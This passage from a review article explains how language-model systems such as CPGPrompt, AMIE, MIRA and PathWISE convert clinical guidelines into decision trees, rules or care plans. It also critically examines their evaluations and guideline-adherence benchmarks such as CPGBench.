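Results also varied widely around the average. In the most successful quarter of trials, the share of patients receiving recommended care rose by 10 to 62 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation between trials, but tools tended to do better when doctors had to give a reason for declining the advice, or could order the recommended test or drug through the tool.

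Clinicians also ignore many of these tools. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) found average uptake of 34.2% across the studies it reviewed, according to a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake. Uptake was higher where developers had checked that the necessary patient data existed and were good enough. A language model can speed up rule-writing, but a clinician still has to read the advice, agree with it and act on it.

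### How CPGPrompt builds and follows a tree

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn a guideline into a decision tree and then take each patient through the tree. It appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and later in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*.

The first model receives the guideline as text or as a picture of a flowchart. If the text is long, the system divides it into segments, has the model make a small tree from each, and joins the trees. Each node has a name, an action to take if the answer is yes, and another node to visit if the answer is no.

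Some nodes check for a single feature, such as a thunderclap headache, which reaches full intensity within seconds. Others require a minimum number of features from a list. In the paper's example, a patient meets the criteria for migraine with at least two of these three: nausea, sensitivity to light, and attacks that interfere with activities.

People then check the tree against the guideline. Deng and colleagues found that the model sometimes miscounted how many features a node required, grouped related checks too loosely, or handled time limits less precisely than symptoms. To address these errors, they refined the instructions, generated the tree again, and corrected some names by hand. This check matters because a mistake in a node affects every patient who reaches it. It is also more practical than checking a model's advice case by case, since clinicians can do it once, before any patient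 uses the system.

A second model answers the questions for each patient. Anna, an invented 34-year-old patient, has had headaches twice a month for a year. The table shows her path through a shortened version of the headache tree.

| Question | Anna's notes | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderclap headache? | Pain builds over an hour | No | Go to the next node |
| Acute glaucoma (a sudden rise in eye pressure)? | No eye pain, normal vision | No | Go to the next node |
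| Unexplained neurological signs? | No weakness or numbness | No | Go to the next node |
| Migraine: nausea? | Feels sick during attacks | Yes | 1 feature |
| Migraine: sensitivity to light? | Closes the curtains | Yes | 2 features |
| Migraine: attacks interfere with activities? | Carries on working | No | Still 2 features, which is enough: manage as migraine |

The model only answers the questions. Ordinary software counts the features, compares the total with the minimum and chooses the branch. It also keeps a log of every question, answer and branch, so a doctor who disagreed with the result could find the answer that led to it.

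CPGPrompt stops at the first node that triggers an action. This is enough for deciding where to send a patient, but not for a personal protocol. If Anna also had high blood pressure, she would need a second tree, and CPGPrompt has no step for reconciling the two results.

### How well it worked

Deng and colleagues tested the system on vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients. They used 128 for headache, 99 for lower back pain and 96 for suspected prostate cancer, and ran each set five times with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They scored whether the system correctly decided to refer the patient, and whether it chose the exact pathway, such as the emergency department or routine treatment for migraine.

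Both scores use F1, which combines precision and recall. For referrals, precision is the share of the system's referrals that were correct, and recall is the share of necessary referrals that it made. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. In the headache test, the system made every necessary referral (recall 1.00) with precision 0.82, which gives an F1 of 0.90. For the exact pathway, Deng and colleagues calculated F1 for each possible action and averaged the results, so rare actions count as much as common ones.

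| Guideline | Vignettes | Patients needing referral | Referral F1 | Referral F1 if everyone is referred | Exact-pathway F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 128 | 98 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Lower back pain | 99 | 99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Prostate cancer | 96 | 91 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The paper's abstract and results table give different figures for headache. For referral, the abstract gives a range of 0.85 to 1.00, but only the table's 0.90 is compatible with the reported precision and recall. For the exact pathway, the abstract gives 0.47 and the table 0.44.

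A system that referred every patient would nearly match CPGPrompt's high referral scores. It would also score 1.00 for back pain, because all 99 patients needed referral, and it would score 0.87 for headache, barely below CPGPrompt. CPGPrompt's precision of 0.82 for headache means that it referred about 21 of the 30 patients who didn't need referral. Deng and colleagues reasonably argue that missing a serious case is usually worse than making an unnecessary referral, but a system that sends most people with harmless headaches to a specialist or an emergency department would not save a health service much work.

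The exact-pathway scores are more informative, and they were lowest where the notes depended on negation. When a vignette said that the patient "denies neurological deficits", for example, the system often referred the patient anyway. On the headache cases written to contain no reason for referral, the exact-pathway F1 was 0.06. The system did better on prostate cancer because that guideline relies on blood test results, and software can easily check whether a number is above 20. It got all the prostate cases without a reason for referral right, though there were only five.

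Timing caused most of the difficulty with back pain. The guideline distinguishes a first episode within the past 12 weeks from pain that has not improved after one to six weeks, and the model sometimes failed to match the dates in a note to the right branch. The counting errors arose earlier, while the first model was building the tree, and people could correct them before the test.

Real patients would probably be harder for CPGPrompt than the test vignettes. A language model wrote the vignettes from the same trees that CPGPrompt then followed, so if a tree misrepresented the guideline, the vignettes could contain the same mistake and CPGPrompt could still score well. In the paper's printed example, the instructions also required the model to state the diagnosis explicitly and leave out symptoms that might suggest another. Three clinicians reviewed ten vignettes from each set and found no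 major errors. But clinic notes are often incomplete or confusing, and Deng and colleagues could not use real notes for privacy reasons. On the other hand, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably misread fewer negations.

### Small errors add up

Each answer in a decision tree must be very reliable, because a patient may pass through many nodes. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it answers eight questions in a row correctly is 0.97⁸, or about 78%. Over 20 questions, the chance falls to 54%. If the model were right 99.5% of the time, it would have a 96% chance of answering all eight correctly.

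Treating errors as independent is a simplification. A single confusing sentence can cause several wrong answers in the same case, so for the same number of errors, more cases are entirely correct than if errors were independent. Some errors are also harmless. If Anna had all three migraine features, the model could miss one and still reach the right result.

The order of the questions determines which patients the errors affect most. CPGPrompt's trees put the most urgent conditions first, so a patient with a thunderclap headache may need only one correct answer, while Anna needs a correct "no" for every warning sign before the system gets to migraine. With eight warning signs and a 3% chance of a false alarm at each, 22% of patients like her would get an unnecessary referral. This fits the test results, in which the system missed no one who needed referral, referred many who didn't, and tended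 to stop too early.

### Models that write the rules

Newer projects use a language model to write formal code, which ordinary software then runs. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to NICE guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first listed the medical terms in the text, then identified the relationships between them, and finally wrote rules such as "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan if the patient has obstructive jaundice". Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text and judged most of them correct.

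The most common error was leaving out a detail, such as the word "urgent". Invented content was rare. The model also made errors with sequence. NICE recommends a particular scan before draining a blocked bile duct, but the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate step. Some statements produced no rule because they concern the health system, such as advice that every regional cancer alliance should provide rapid access to a type of scan.

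Oncologists rather than a model wrote the 20 pancreatic cancer vignettes for the final test, so it avoids the circularity of CPGPrompt's evaluation. About one in ten of the recommendations the rules produced was wrong (precision 0.89), and the rules missed nearly a quarter of those they should have produced (recall 0.77), giving an F1 of 0.825. Omissions are particularly easy to overlook in a personal protocol, because a patient who sees a plausible plan has no reason to suspect that a test is missing.

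Sometimes the guideline itself makes conversion difficult. *PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used models from Anthropic and Google to convert five NHS cancer flowcharts into CQL. The official CQL compiler accepted all the results, but it checks whether code is valid, not whether it is medically complete. In the most successful set-up, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for every step, only 89 of the 182 nodes (48.9%) became complete rules that required no assumptions. A combination of Claude and Google's Gemini produced 68 (37.4%). When the system could not translate a node, it inserted a placeholder that always counts as "no" and flagged it for a clinician.

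Ambiguous wording accounted for 79% of the problems that the models found. The lung cancer flowchart, for instance, refers to a "high risk of lung cancer" without giving a threshold. Programmers who chose one would be making a medical decision that the guideline's authors had avoided. The models also found contradictory thresholds for a stool test in the bowel cancer flowchart, a problem that NHS England had identified in a separate review. Guideline panels could use this kind of conversion to find gaps and contradictions before they publish.

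When Abioye and colleagues ran the code on 25 invented patients, it assigned 18 to the correct pathway. For the other seven, it listed questions for a clinician to answer, which is safer than guessing but means those cases still need a clinician's input.

*MedGuideX* (2026) instead uses code to train a language model in the logic of guidelines. Its software extracts each recommendation's population, condition, action, exceptions and strength of evidence, builds a decision tree, and converts the tree into a short program. It discards any recommendation that does not fit the form "if this condition, then this action". That makes the programs easier to check, but it probably removes advice such as asking patients what matters most to them, which was central to the 79-year-old's care.

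### Which steps to leave to the model

CPGPrompt has a model answer every question in the decision tree. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, a system in which the model does less. The model extracts the relevant facts from the patient's record, fixed code applies the guideline to those facts, and the model writes up the resulting plan. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the code, and the researchers tested and reviewed it before use.

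Lu and colleagues gave a model and the code the same facts about people with lung cancer and had each choose which treatment scenario applied. The code agreed with the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The model agreed in 59.5% when its instructions included the guideline's own rules. Having it reason step by step made almost no difference (58.3%), and also adding nine worked examples lowered agreement to 35.4%.

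The study used only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, so a leading model would probably narrow the gap. But fixed code would still give the same answer every time for the same facts, cost almost nothing to run, and let a developer change a threshold in one place when a panel revises its guideline.

But the code depends on the facts it receives. The same code chose the right scenario in 67.0% of cases when the model extracted the facts in a fixed format, but in only 24.7% when the model supplied a free-text summary and its own estimate of the cancer's stage. Gupta and colleagues likewise traced most of the errors in their vignette test to facts that the model had missed or added while reading the case. If a model misses the line about smoking in Paul's record, even a perfectly written rule will classify him as ineligible for a statin.

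## Agents that read guidelines and plan care

A developer who turns guidelines into rules has to repeat the work for each new guideline and revise the rules after each update. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) does not need these rules. During a text conversation, it questions the patient, finds the relevant guidelines, reads them in full and writes a plan. Palepu and colleagues described the system in a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026). In the same week, the journal published a paper on MIRA, an agent that orders tests and treatments in a simulated hospital record system.

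An earlier version of AMIE focused on diagnosis. The later version also has to choose tests and treatments and revise them over several visits, which is closer to what a personal health protocol requires.

### A fast agent and a slow one

People expect a chat reply within seconds, but AMIE takes more than a minute to search the guidelines and write a plan. It therefore divides the work between two agents, both running on Google's Gemini models. The dialogue agent talks to the patient. For each message, it decides what to ask or answer next, drafts a reply, and revises the draft against a set of criteria. It also keeps a case file across visits, with a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan. Google trained this agent partly on simulated conversations between doctors and patients.

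The planning agent works in the background, reviewing the case and updating the plan every few messages. The updated plan helps the dialogue agent decide what to ask. In reply to a peer reviewer, Palepu and colleagues acknowledged that the plan can lag a few messages behind the conversation. For example, it may not immediately include an allergy that a patient mentions late in the conversation. But the dialogue agent can read the whole conversation, and the planning agent writes a final plan at the end.

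### From 627 documents to one plan

AMIE's library for the study contained 527 NICE documents and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a British reference work for clinicians that adds expert opinion where evidence is scarce. Together they total about 10.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Gemini could process only two million at once, so AMIE had to select material from the library.

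1. Before any patient arrives, a model writes a short abstract of each document, covering the patients, conditions, tests and treatments it deals with.
2. For each case, the planning agent writes up to five search queries. Software compares them with the titles and abstracts and takes the closest matches from each collection in turn, up to 256,000 tokens. That is about six documents.
3. Meanwhile, the agent writes four draft plans from the patient's details alone.
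4. In a final step, the model reads the drafts and the full text of the selected documents, and merges everything into one plan with citations.

Kabak's system for doctors, by contrast, retrieves short passages. Guidelines in AMIE's library typically run 30 to 50 pages, and a recommendation on one page may have an exception on another. Giving the model the whole document provides both.

AMIE writes its drafts without the guidelines. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* explains that this saves time, because searching and drafting can happen at once. Even so, the full process takes about 80 seconds. When the developers reviewed samples with clinicians, they also found that several drafts together covered a wider range of tests and treatments. However, the first ideas come from the model's training, so the final step has to correct any outdated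 advice.

Software also makes the model follow a fixed template, in which it must analyse the patient, set goals, and then list actions with their sources. The source field accepts only permitted values, so the model can't cite a guideline that doesn't exist, but it can still cite a real guideline for advice that isn't in it.

The developers tuned this design on 20 practice scenarios, where the search found more than 90% of the guidelines that the scenario writers had chosen. Another Gemini model then compared AMIE's plans with clinicians' plans. It preferred AMIE's in 82% of comparisons when the planning agent used simple reasoning and no guidelines, and in 94% with the full design. Language models tend to favour text written by language models, so neither figure shows that AMIE plans better than clinicians. The 12-point increase is better evidence that the full design improved AMIE's plans,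 since the same bias probably affected both versions.

### A sample plan

The supplement includes a plan for Gurmeet, a fictional patient with headaches, sweating and high blood pressure. He has an undiagnosed phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases hormones that raise blood pressure.

| Part of the plan | Example | Documents cited |
|---|---|---|
| During the visit | Measure blood pressure in both arms | NICE and BMJ on high blood pressure |
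| Tests to order | Blood and urine tests for by-products of the tumour's hormones | BMJ on phaeochromocytoma, NICE on high blood pressure |
| Treatment | A short course of a painkiller such as paracetamol | None |
| Follow-up | Appointment in one to two weeks | None |
| When to seek help | Severe headaches, palpitations or excessive sweating | All three of the above |

This plan has most of the parts that a personal health protocol needs, and 10 of its 14 items cite at least one document. But the citations are to whole documents, so a doctor checking one may have to search dozens of pages. The plan also omits the strength of each recommendation, apart from an occasional word such as "consider".

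A peer reviewer compared the plan with the BMJ guidance and noticed that the plan did not mention genetic testing after the diagnosis or consider whether Gurmeet's blood pressure was already an emergency. Palepu and colleagues agreed that genetic testing was missing and added a note about both points. Citations can help a reader check the advice in a plan, but not find what the plan left out.

### The test with patient actors

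Medical schools often examine students by having them treat actors who play patients. Palepu and colleagues adapted this format to compare AMIE with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India, who had a median of nine years' experience after training. Actors played each of 100 scenarios twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without being told which was which. Each scenario consisted of three text chats at least a day apart, with new symptoms, test results or responses to treatment in each chat.

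The scenarios covered 50 conditions, from migraine to heart failure. Each condition had two scenarios, and the second was harder because the patient gave inconsistent information, had another illness, or both. AMIE and the doctors could search the same 627 documents. The doctors could also reread earlier conversations and spend as long as they liked reading the guidelines after each chat. Both then filled in a form with their diagnosis, their plan and the guidelines they considered relevant, and specialists graded the results without knowing who had produced them.

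In the preprint, one specialist graded each case. AMIE's plan was appropriate overall in 88% of first visits, compared with 74% for the doctors, but the gap was no longer statistically significant at later visits. After a reviewer asked how well graders agreed, the team obtained three ratings for every case and used the median. The gap remains at all three visits in the revised results, which are in the peer review file.

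| Share of cases with a favourable rating (AMIE / doctors) | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Treatments aligned with guidelines | 91% / 78% | 93% / 75% | 97% / 79% |
| Relevant guidelines selected | 91% / 87% | 92% / 94% | 91% / 92% |
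| No conflict with guidelines, or a justified one | 88% / 81% | 86% / 82% | 85% / 83% |
| Inappropriate tests avoided | 91% / 82% | 91% / 86% | 88% / 90% |

The differences in the first four rows are statistically significant at every visit, and those in the last three rows are not significant at any. Because AMIE and the doctors handled the same scenarios, the comparison depends on the scenarios where they differed. At the first visit, both plans were appropriate in 70 scenarios and neither plan was appropriate in three. Only AMIE's plan was appropriate in 25, and only the doctor's was in two.

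The result for guideline adherence changed little with the extra raters. In the preprint, AMIE's treatments matched the guidelines in 89% of first visits, compared with 75% for the doctors' treatments, and the gaps were similar at later visits. The doctors found the relevant guidelines about as often as AMIE did, so their lower score probably came from how they used them. Some of their departures from the guidelines may have been sensible, since AMIE's lead was small and possibly due to chance when graders allowed for justified conflicts.

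The largest gap was in precision, meaning whether a plan specified details such as the drug, dose and duration. Patients need these details to follow a plan at home. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the doctors were typing into a blank form, while ordering software in a clinic often fills in standard doses.

Another reviewer doubted a result in the preprint, which reported less than a 1 in 1,000 probability that a difference between 100% and 98% in appropriate follow-up arose by chance. If only two cases in 100 differ, that probability is 50%. The team found a software error that had affected five of its 45 tests, and corrected them.

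### Objections to the test

The scenarios suited a system that reads guidelines. Their writers based each one on a NICE document and a BMJ document, wrote a reference plan consistent with both, and added both documents to the library, so AMIE always had a relevant guideline to find. No such guideline exists for the 79-year-old woman with five diseases. Some scenarios included several illnesses, but the main results combine them with the simpler cases, so those results can't show how well AMIE reconciles conflicting advice.

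A reviewer also asked whether it was fair to grade doctors from Canada and India against British guidelines. Palepu and colleagues replied that doctors outside Britain also use or adapt these guidelines, and that the participants had unlimited time to read them. They accepted that the participants may have been less familiar with the British guidelines than with local ones. Using each country's own guidelines would have tested the doctors better, but it would have made the cases harder to compare.

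The quality of the doctors' work was a more serious concern. One reviewer read two sample cases and found that in the first, about rheumatoid arthritis, the doctor had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The authors replied that they had chosen the samples to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides, and that real doctors vary too. Two cases are too few to judge the doctors' work overall. The authors later agreed to release all 120 scenarios with AMIE's output, which will help outsiders judge AMIE more than it helps them judge the doctors.

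The same reviewer tried AMIE and found it slow, and said it asked so many questions that it resembled a medical student. The authors attributed the delay to shared servers and noted that actors and specialists had preferred AMIE's conversations. The reviewer also worried about errors in its intermediate reasoning. In a case of depression, that reasoning included a plan to warn the patient about irrelevant symptoms of heart attack and stroke, but the warning did not appear in the final plan. Nobody knows how often this happens, because experts would have to read more than 1,200 long records of AMIE's reasoning to find out. The authors had tried adding agents to check the reasoning and citations, but these made the system slower and the plans only slightly better.

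Even with perfect grading, the study could not show whether AMIE improves health, because the patients were actors and nobody took the treatments. The actors and AMIE communicated only by text, so AMIE couldn't hear breathlessness or see a rash. Scenarios meant to span weeks or months took a few days. Google has also tested AMIE's history-taking with real patients at an academic medical centre, with a human monitoring each conversation.

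### Questions about medicines

The team built a separate test of medication knowledge, RxQA. It has 600 multiple-choice questions, half based on US drug labels and half on the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines. In one question, a 68-year-old woman's blood pressure has fallen after a bee sting, and the test-taker must choose the right first dose of an antihistamine and how to give it. Three doctors in each country answered the questions from memory and then with the relevant drug information, whereas AMIE had to find that information itself.

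| Questions | Doctors, from memory | Doctors, with reference | AMIE, from memory | AMIE, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | 46.5% | 67.4% | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Harder (318) | 41.5% | 47.8% | 50.6% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Both did better with references, but neither reached 75% even on the easier questions. AMIE led on both sets of questions, but its lead was statistically significant only on the harder ones.

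Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model behind AMIE, drafted the test questions, and the team kept only those that the model answered correctly with the drug information and incorrectly without it. This made the test unusually hard, so the scores don't mean that AMIE would get a quarter or more of ordinary prescriptions wrong. It may also have favoured AMIE when it could look things up. Pharmacists then revised the questions and chose the correct answers without seeing the model's choice, which reduces the problem.

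Newer models do only slightly better. With the references, GPT-5 and a version of AMIE running on Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 76.3% on the US questions, and OpenAI's o3 scored 76.5%. Some of the official answers may be debatable, since three different systems reached almost the same limit and a single pharmacist revised each question.

### How much AMIE's design adds

A third reviewer asked whether AMIE's results came from its design or just from a capable model. To find out, the team recreated the study entirely in software, with one model playing the patients and another grading the conversations and plans. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compares 12 combinations of models and agents, including these four.

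| System | Family history questions rated well | Plan rated appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with a simple prompt | 64% | 78% |
| AMIE as tested with actors | 90% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with AMIE's two agents | 97% | 94% |

AMIE was much better than its base model at asking about family history, but its plans scored slightly lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released about a year after the base model, did better on both measures with no special design, and adding AMIE's agents to it made almost no difference.

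Gemini 2.5 Flash also simulated the patients and did the grading. It may have favoured its own style, and it did not check plans against guidelines. Still, the gap between the two generations is large. Palepu and colleagues accepted that better models may make parts of their design unnecessary, and described their evaluation method as the more lasting contribution. Retrieval would still supply current guidelines and give doctors a source to check.

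### MIRA: acting inside the record

AMIE writes its plan as text, so someone else would have to order the tests and prescriptions. MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) places these orders itself, though so far only in a simulation. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it chats with a simulated patient, chooses from more than 85,000 options to order tests, interprets the results, and then prescribes drugs, schedules procedures and arranges admission. Its developers tested it on records from more than 500 real emergency cases. It diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly on average, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians.

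Those figures measure diagnosis, and treatment was harder to grade. The peer reviews of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the MIRA paper, show how the scoring can mislead. In the first submitted version, the agent matched 94.6% of the medicines patients were already taking, while the physicians matched 5.1%. The physicians had often written "continue home meds", a normal instruction that the scoring counted as no match.

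Reviewers of that version had other objections to the comparison. Four of the six physicians were still in training, and none was a certified emergency specialist. The developers had excluded patients whose diagnosis was unclear. Every remaining patient had needed admission, so the comparison could not test whether the agent would send someone home when appropriate. The agent received no result if it ordered a test the hospital had not done. It also requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the records, compared with 34.6% for the physicians, which could reflect thoroughness or excessive testing.

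The two studies also use different standards for good care. AMIE's reference plans come from guidelines, while MIRA's reference answers come largely from what one academic hospital did. A reviewer pointed out that nobody had shown the hospital's care to be ideal, and asked how it compared with guidelines. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) reports that MIRA's treatment decisions agreed with guidelines, although in the first version a language model from the same family as the agent judged the agreement.

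Computational biologist Alfonso Valencia called both systems significant technical advances but stressed that hospitals are not yet using them (Science Media Centre Spain, *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, 2026).

### A personal agent for daily life

Google's Personal Health Agent, a prototype Xu and Heydari presented in 2025, is for everyday questions outside the clinic. Its data science agent analyses records from wearable devices and health tests, a medical knowledge agent interprets the findings in light of the person's health, and a coaching agent helps the person set goals and tracks their progress.

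Suppose Paul wears a fitness tracker and asks whether his evening walks are doing any good. The data agent would have to turn this vague question into a calculation, for example by comparing his resting heart rate before and after he started walking. The knowledge agent could explain what a small drop in that rate means for a man of 55 who smokes. The coach might ask what stops him from walking at weekends. This kind of agent could help Paul carry out a plan between appointments, whereas AMIE's plans come from a few consultations.

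The developers evaluated the agents separately and together on ten tasks. Health experts and users spent more than 1,100 hours on the evaluation and provided over 7,000 ratings and other annotations. They generally preferred the combined system to a single agent, which supports dividing the work among several agents. But they were judging analyses, answers and conversations, so the results do not show whether anyone walked more or had lower blood pressure afterwards.

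### How closely each system follows named guidelines

AMIE is the most closely tied to particular guidelines. Its developers chose the documents in its library, most items in its sample plan cite one, and graders checked its advice against the same texts. In the published accounts of MIRA, guidelines serve mainly as a standard for judging its decisions. The Personal Health Agent starts from the user's data and draws on general medical knowledge, so an answer may agree with NICE or the ACC/AHA without showing which body it follows.

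A fixed library lets a health provider choose whose guidelines the system uses, and replacing a document is much quicker than rebuilding a decision tree. Palepu and colleagues suggest that a clinic in a poorer country could replace the NICE and BMJ documents with World Health Organization guidelines, and that a health system could update the library during a drug shortage.

The actor study did not test whether AMIE's advice would change with its guideline library. AMIE's four drafts come from the model's training, so a well-known American or British recommendation could remain in the final plan even if a new library contradicted it. A simple test would be to run Paul's case twice, once with the Task Force's statin recommendation and once with the ACC/AHA's, and see whether "prescribe" changes to a weaker suggestion.

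## Benchmarks of whether models know and follow guidelines

Google needed actors, 21 doctors and a panel of specialists to test AMIE on 100 scenarios. A benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with scoring rules, is much cheaper to run. It can cover thousands of recommendations, and researchers can repeat it whenever a company releases a new model.

### Cancer advice since 2023

In 2023 Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 to recommend treatments for 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancer. They worded each request in four ways and compared the 104 answers with NCCN guidelines. The ASCO Post's *How Guideline-Concordant Are Cancer Treatment Recommendations From ChatGPT?* reports that 98% of the answers included at least one treatment that agreed with the guidelines, but 34% of those also included one that did not fully agree. In 12.5% of cases, ChatGPT invented advice that is not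 in the guidelines. The scorers all agreed in only 62% of cases, partly because some answers were vague.

Researchers still cite the finding that about a third of an OpenAI model's advice departed from guidelines, although OpenAI replaced that model long ago. *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, a study of thyroid cancer, is one paper that cites the finding.

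Later studies of cancer advice have mostly been small and have used different cases and scoring, so they don't show a clear trend. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* ran 30 cases through ChatGPT three times each and took the majority answer. ChatGPT's answers fully matched German guidelines in 21 cases, deviated slightly in four and seriously in five. In *Oropharyngeal cancer management in the era of artificial intelligence for optimal decision-making*, 21 of 28 answers from four chatbots largely matched throat cancer guidelines.

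Other studies compare models with tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* found about 60% to 70% agreement, and noted that a disagreement may reflect local practice or the patient's situation rather than an error. However, the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of 107 decisions, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with it 72% of the time.

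*CancerGUIDE* (2025) adds a check on the model's reliability. Oncologists matched 121 lung cancer cases to the right NCCN pathway, an agent predicted the pathway, and a second model estimated whether the prediction was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, the second model would score the correct one higher about 80% of the time. These scores could help a clinic decide which plans to review first, but they are too unreliable to replace the review.

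### How CPGBench works

CPGBench covers far more of medicine. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) introduced it in March 2026 in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They built it in four steps, mostly with language models:

1. They collected 6,115 documents from the US, Canada, the UK, Germany, Australia, Japan, mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and from two international organisations, the World Health Organization and a European society for digestive disorders.
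2. GPT-4o removed position papers and consensus statements, leaving 4,792 guidelines. Of these, 3,418 dated from 2015 or later.
3. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations, along with the situation, action and goal of each.
4. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation for each recommendation, in which a clinician applies it to a patient.

One of the recommendations, from NICE, is that people who have had weight-loss surgery and are pregnant or planning a pregnancy should contact their surgical unit for advice on folic acid and other nutrients. Suppose the patient in the conversation, Maria, has had a gastric bypass, hopes to become pregnant and asks which vitamins to take. CPGBench would use her conversation to score three abilities.

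| Ability | What the model receives | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the recommendation | The whole conversation | Picking out the advice to contact the surgical unit |
| Naming its source | The whole conversation | Giving the title of the NICE guideline |
| Acting on it | The conversation up to Maria's question | Giving her that advice in the next reply |

GPT-4o judges whether each answer matches the original recommendation or title. When a model advises Maria, it receives no guideline text or instruction to follow guidelines, so the test measures what it does by default.

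### What the eight models scored

The last column covers 6,632 safety-critical recommendations, where an omission, delay or mistake could cause severe harm or death within hours or days.

| Model | Recognised | Named source | Acted on it | Acted on it, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
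| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

Every model recognised recommendations more often than it acted on them. This is unsurprising, because the advice is already in the conversation when the model only has to recognise it. GPT-5 recognised fewer recommendations than DeepSeek-R1 but acted on more.

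The low scores for naming sources matter less for a system with a fixed library, such as AMIE.

Models acted on recommendations most often in preventive medicine, where even the weakest model exceeded 32%. In radiology and thoracic surgery, no model reached 55%. Paul's statin falls in one of the areas where models did better. GPT-5 was better than the DeepSeek and Qwen models at naming guidelines from most places, but not from mainland China, where the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen are based.

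### How far to trust the scores

Tan and colleagues recruited 56 clinicians in China to review 1,500 of the conversations. Nearly all contained the intended recommendation and led up to it reasonably. But the clinicians rated more than half as only partly medically sound, for example because the simulated clinician had left out a treatment's risks or alternatives.

Clinicians and postgraduate medical students also checked GPT-4o's judgments. Their agreement with it was 0.84 for recognising recommendations, 0.62 for naming sources and 0.70 for acting on recommendations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures exclude answers that the human reviewers considered partly right, which made up about 41% of the recognition sample and 44% of the action sample.

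GPT-4o had to mark each of those answers right or wrong. It accepted 80% of the partly right answers on recognition but only 43% of those on action. If each had earned half a point instead, the gap between recognition and action scores would have shrunk by roughly 15 percentage points in the checked samples. That would remove nearly all of GPT-5's 16-point gap, if its answers were typical, but well under half of DeepSeek-R1's 40-point gap. Most of the models are probably better at recognition than at action, but the published scores exaggerate the difference.

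The action test is also narrow, so a model that first asked Maria which operation she had would lose the point, though a good clinician might ask the same question. Yet a vague answer can earn the point. In one case, the guideline recommended a particular drug for an eye cancer, but GPT-4o was marked correct for mentioning immunotherapy in general.

Each case accepts only one guideline's advice. The conversations are meant to reflect the country the guideline comes from, but guidelines from the same country can differ. In a case based on the US Task Force's statin recommendation, a model that followed the ACC/AHA could lose the point. A model that gave newer advice could also lose it, because the library includes guidelines from as far back as 2015.

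A low score is therefore good evidence that a model often omits the expected advice, but it does not measure the share of patients who would receive bad advice.

### Results for 2026 models

The eight models tested on CPGBench date from April 2024 to August 2025, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones. On other benchmarks, 2026 models recall guidelines almost perfectly but still have trouble applying them to patients.

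Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Every model correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. The models earned between 29% and 66% of the points when given a description of a patient and a specific question, and between 18% and 45% when they had to find the problem in a real laboratory report themselves.

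On the laboratory reports, the models averaged 77% for identifying the relevant information but only 16% for recommending the right next steps. However, the marking was strict, and some points required the model to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, even though the instructions asked only for an interpretation of the case. All the materials were in Chinese, and a model that relied on equivalent international advice could lose points. No doctors took the test for comparison.

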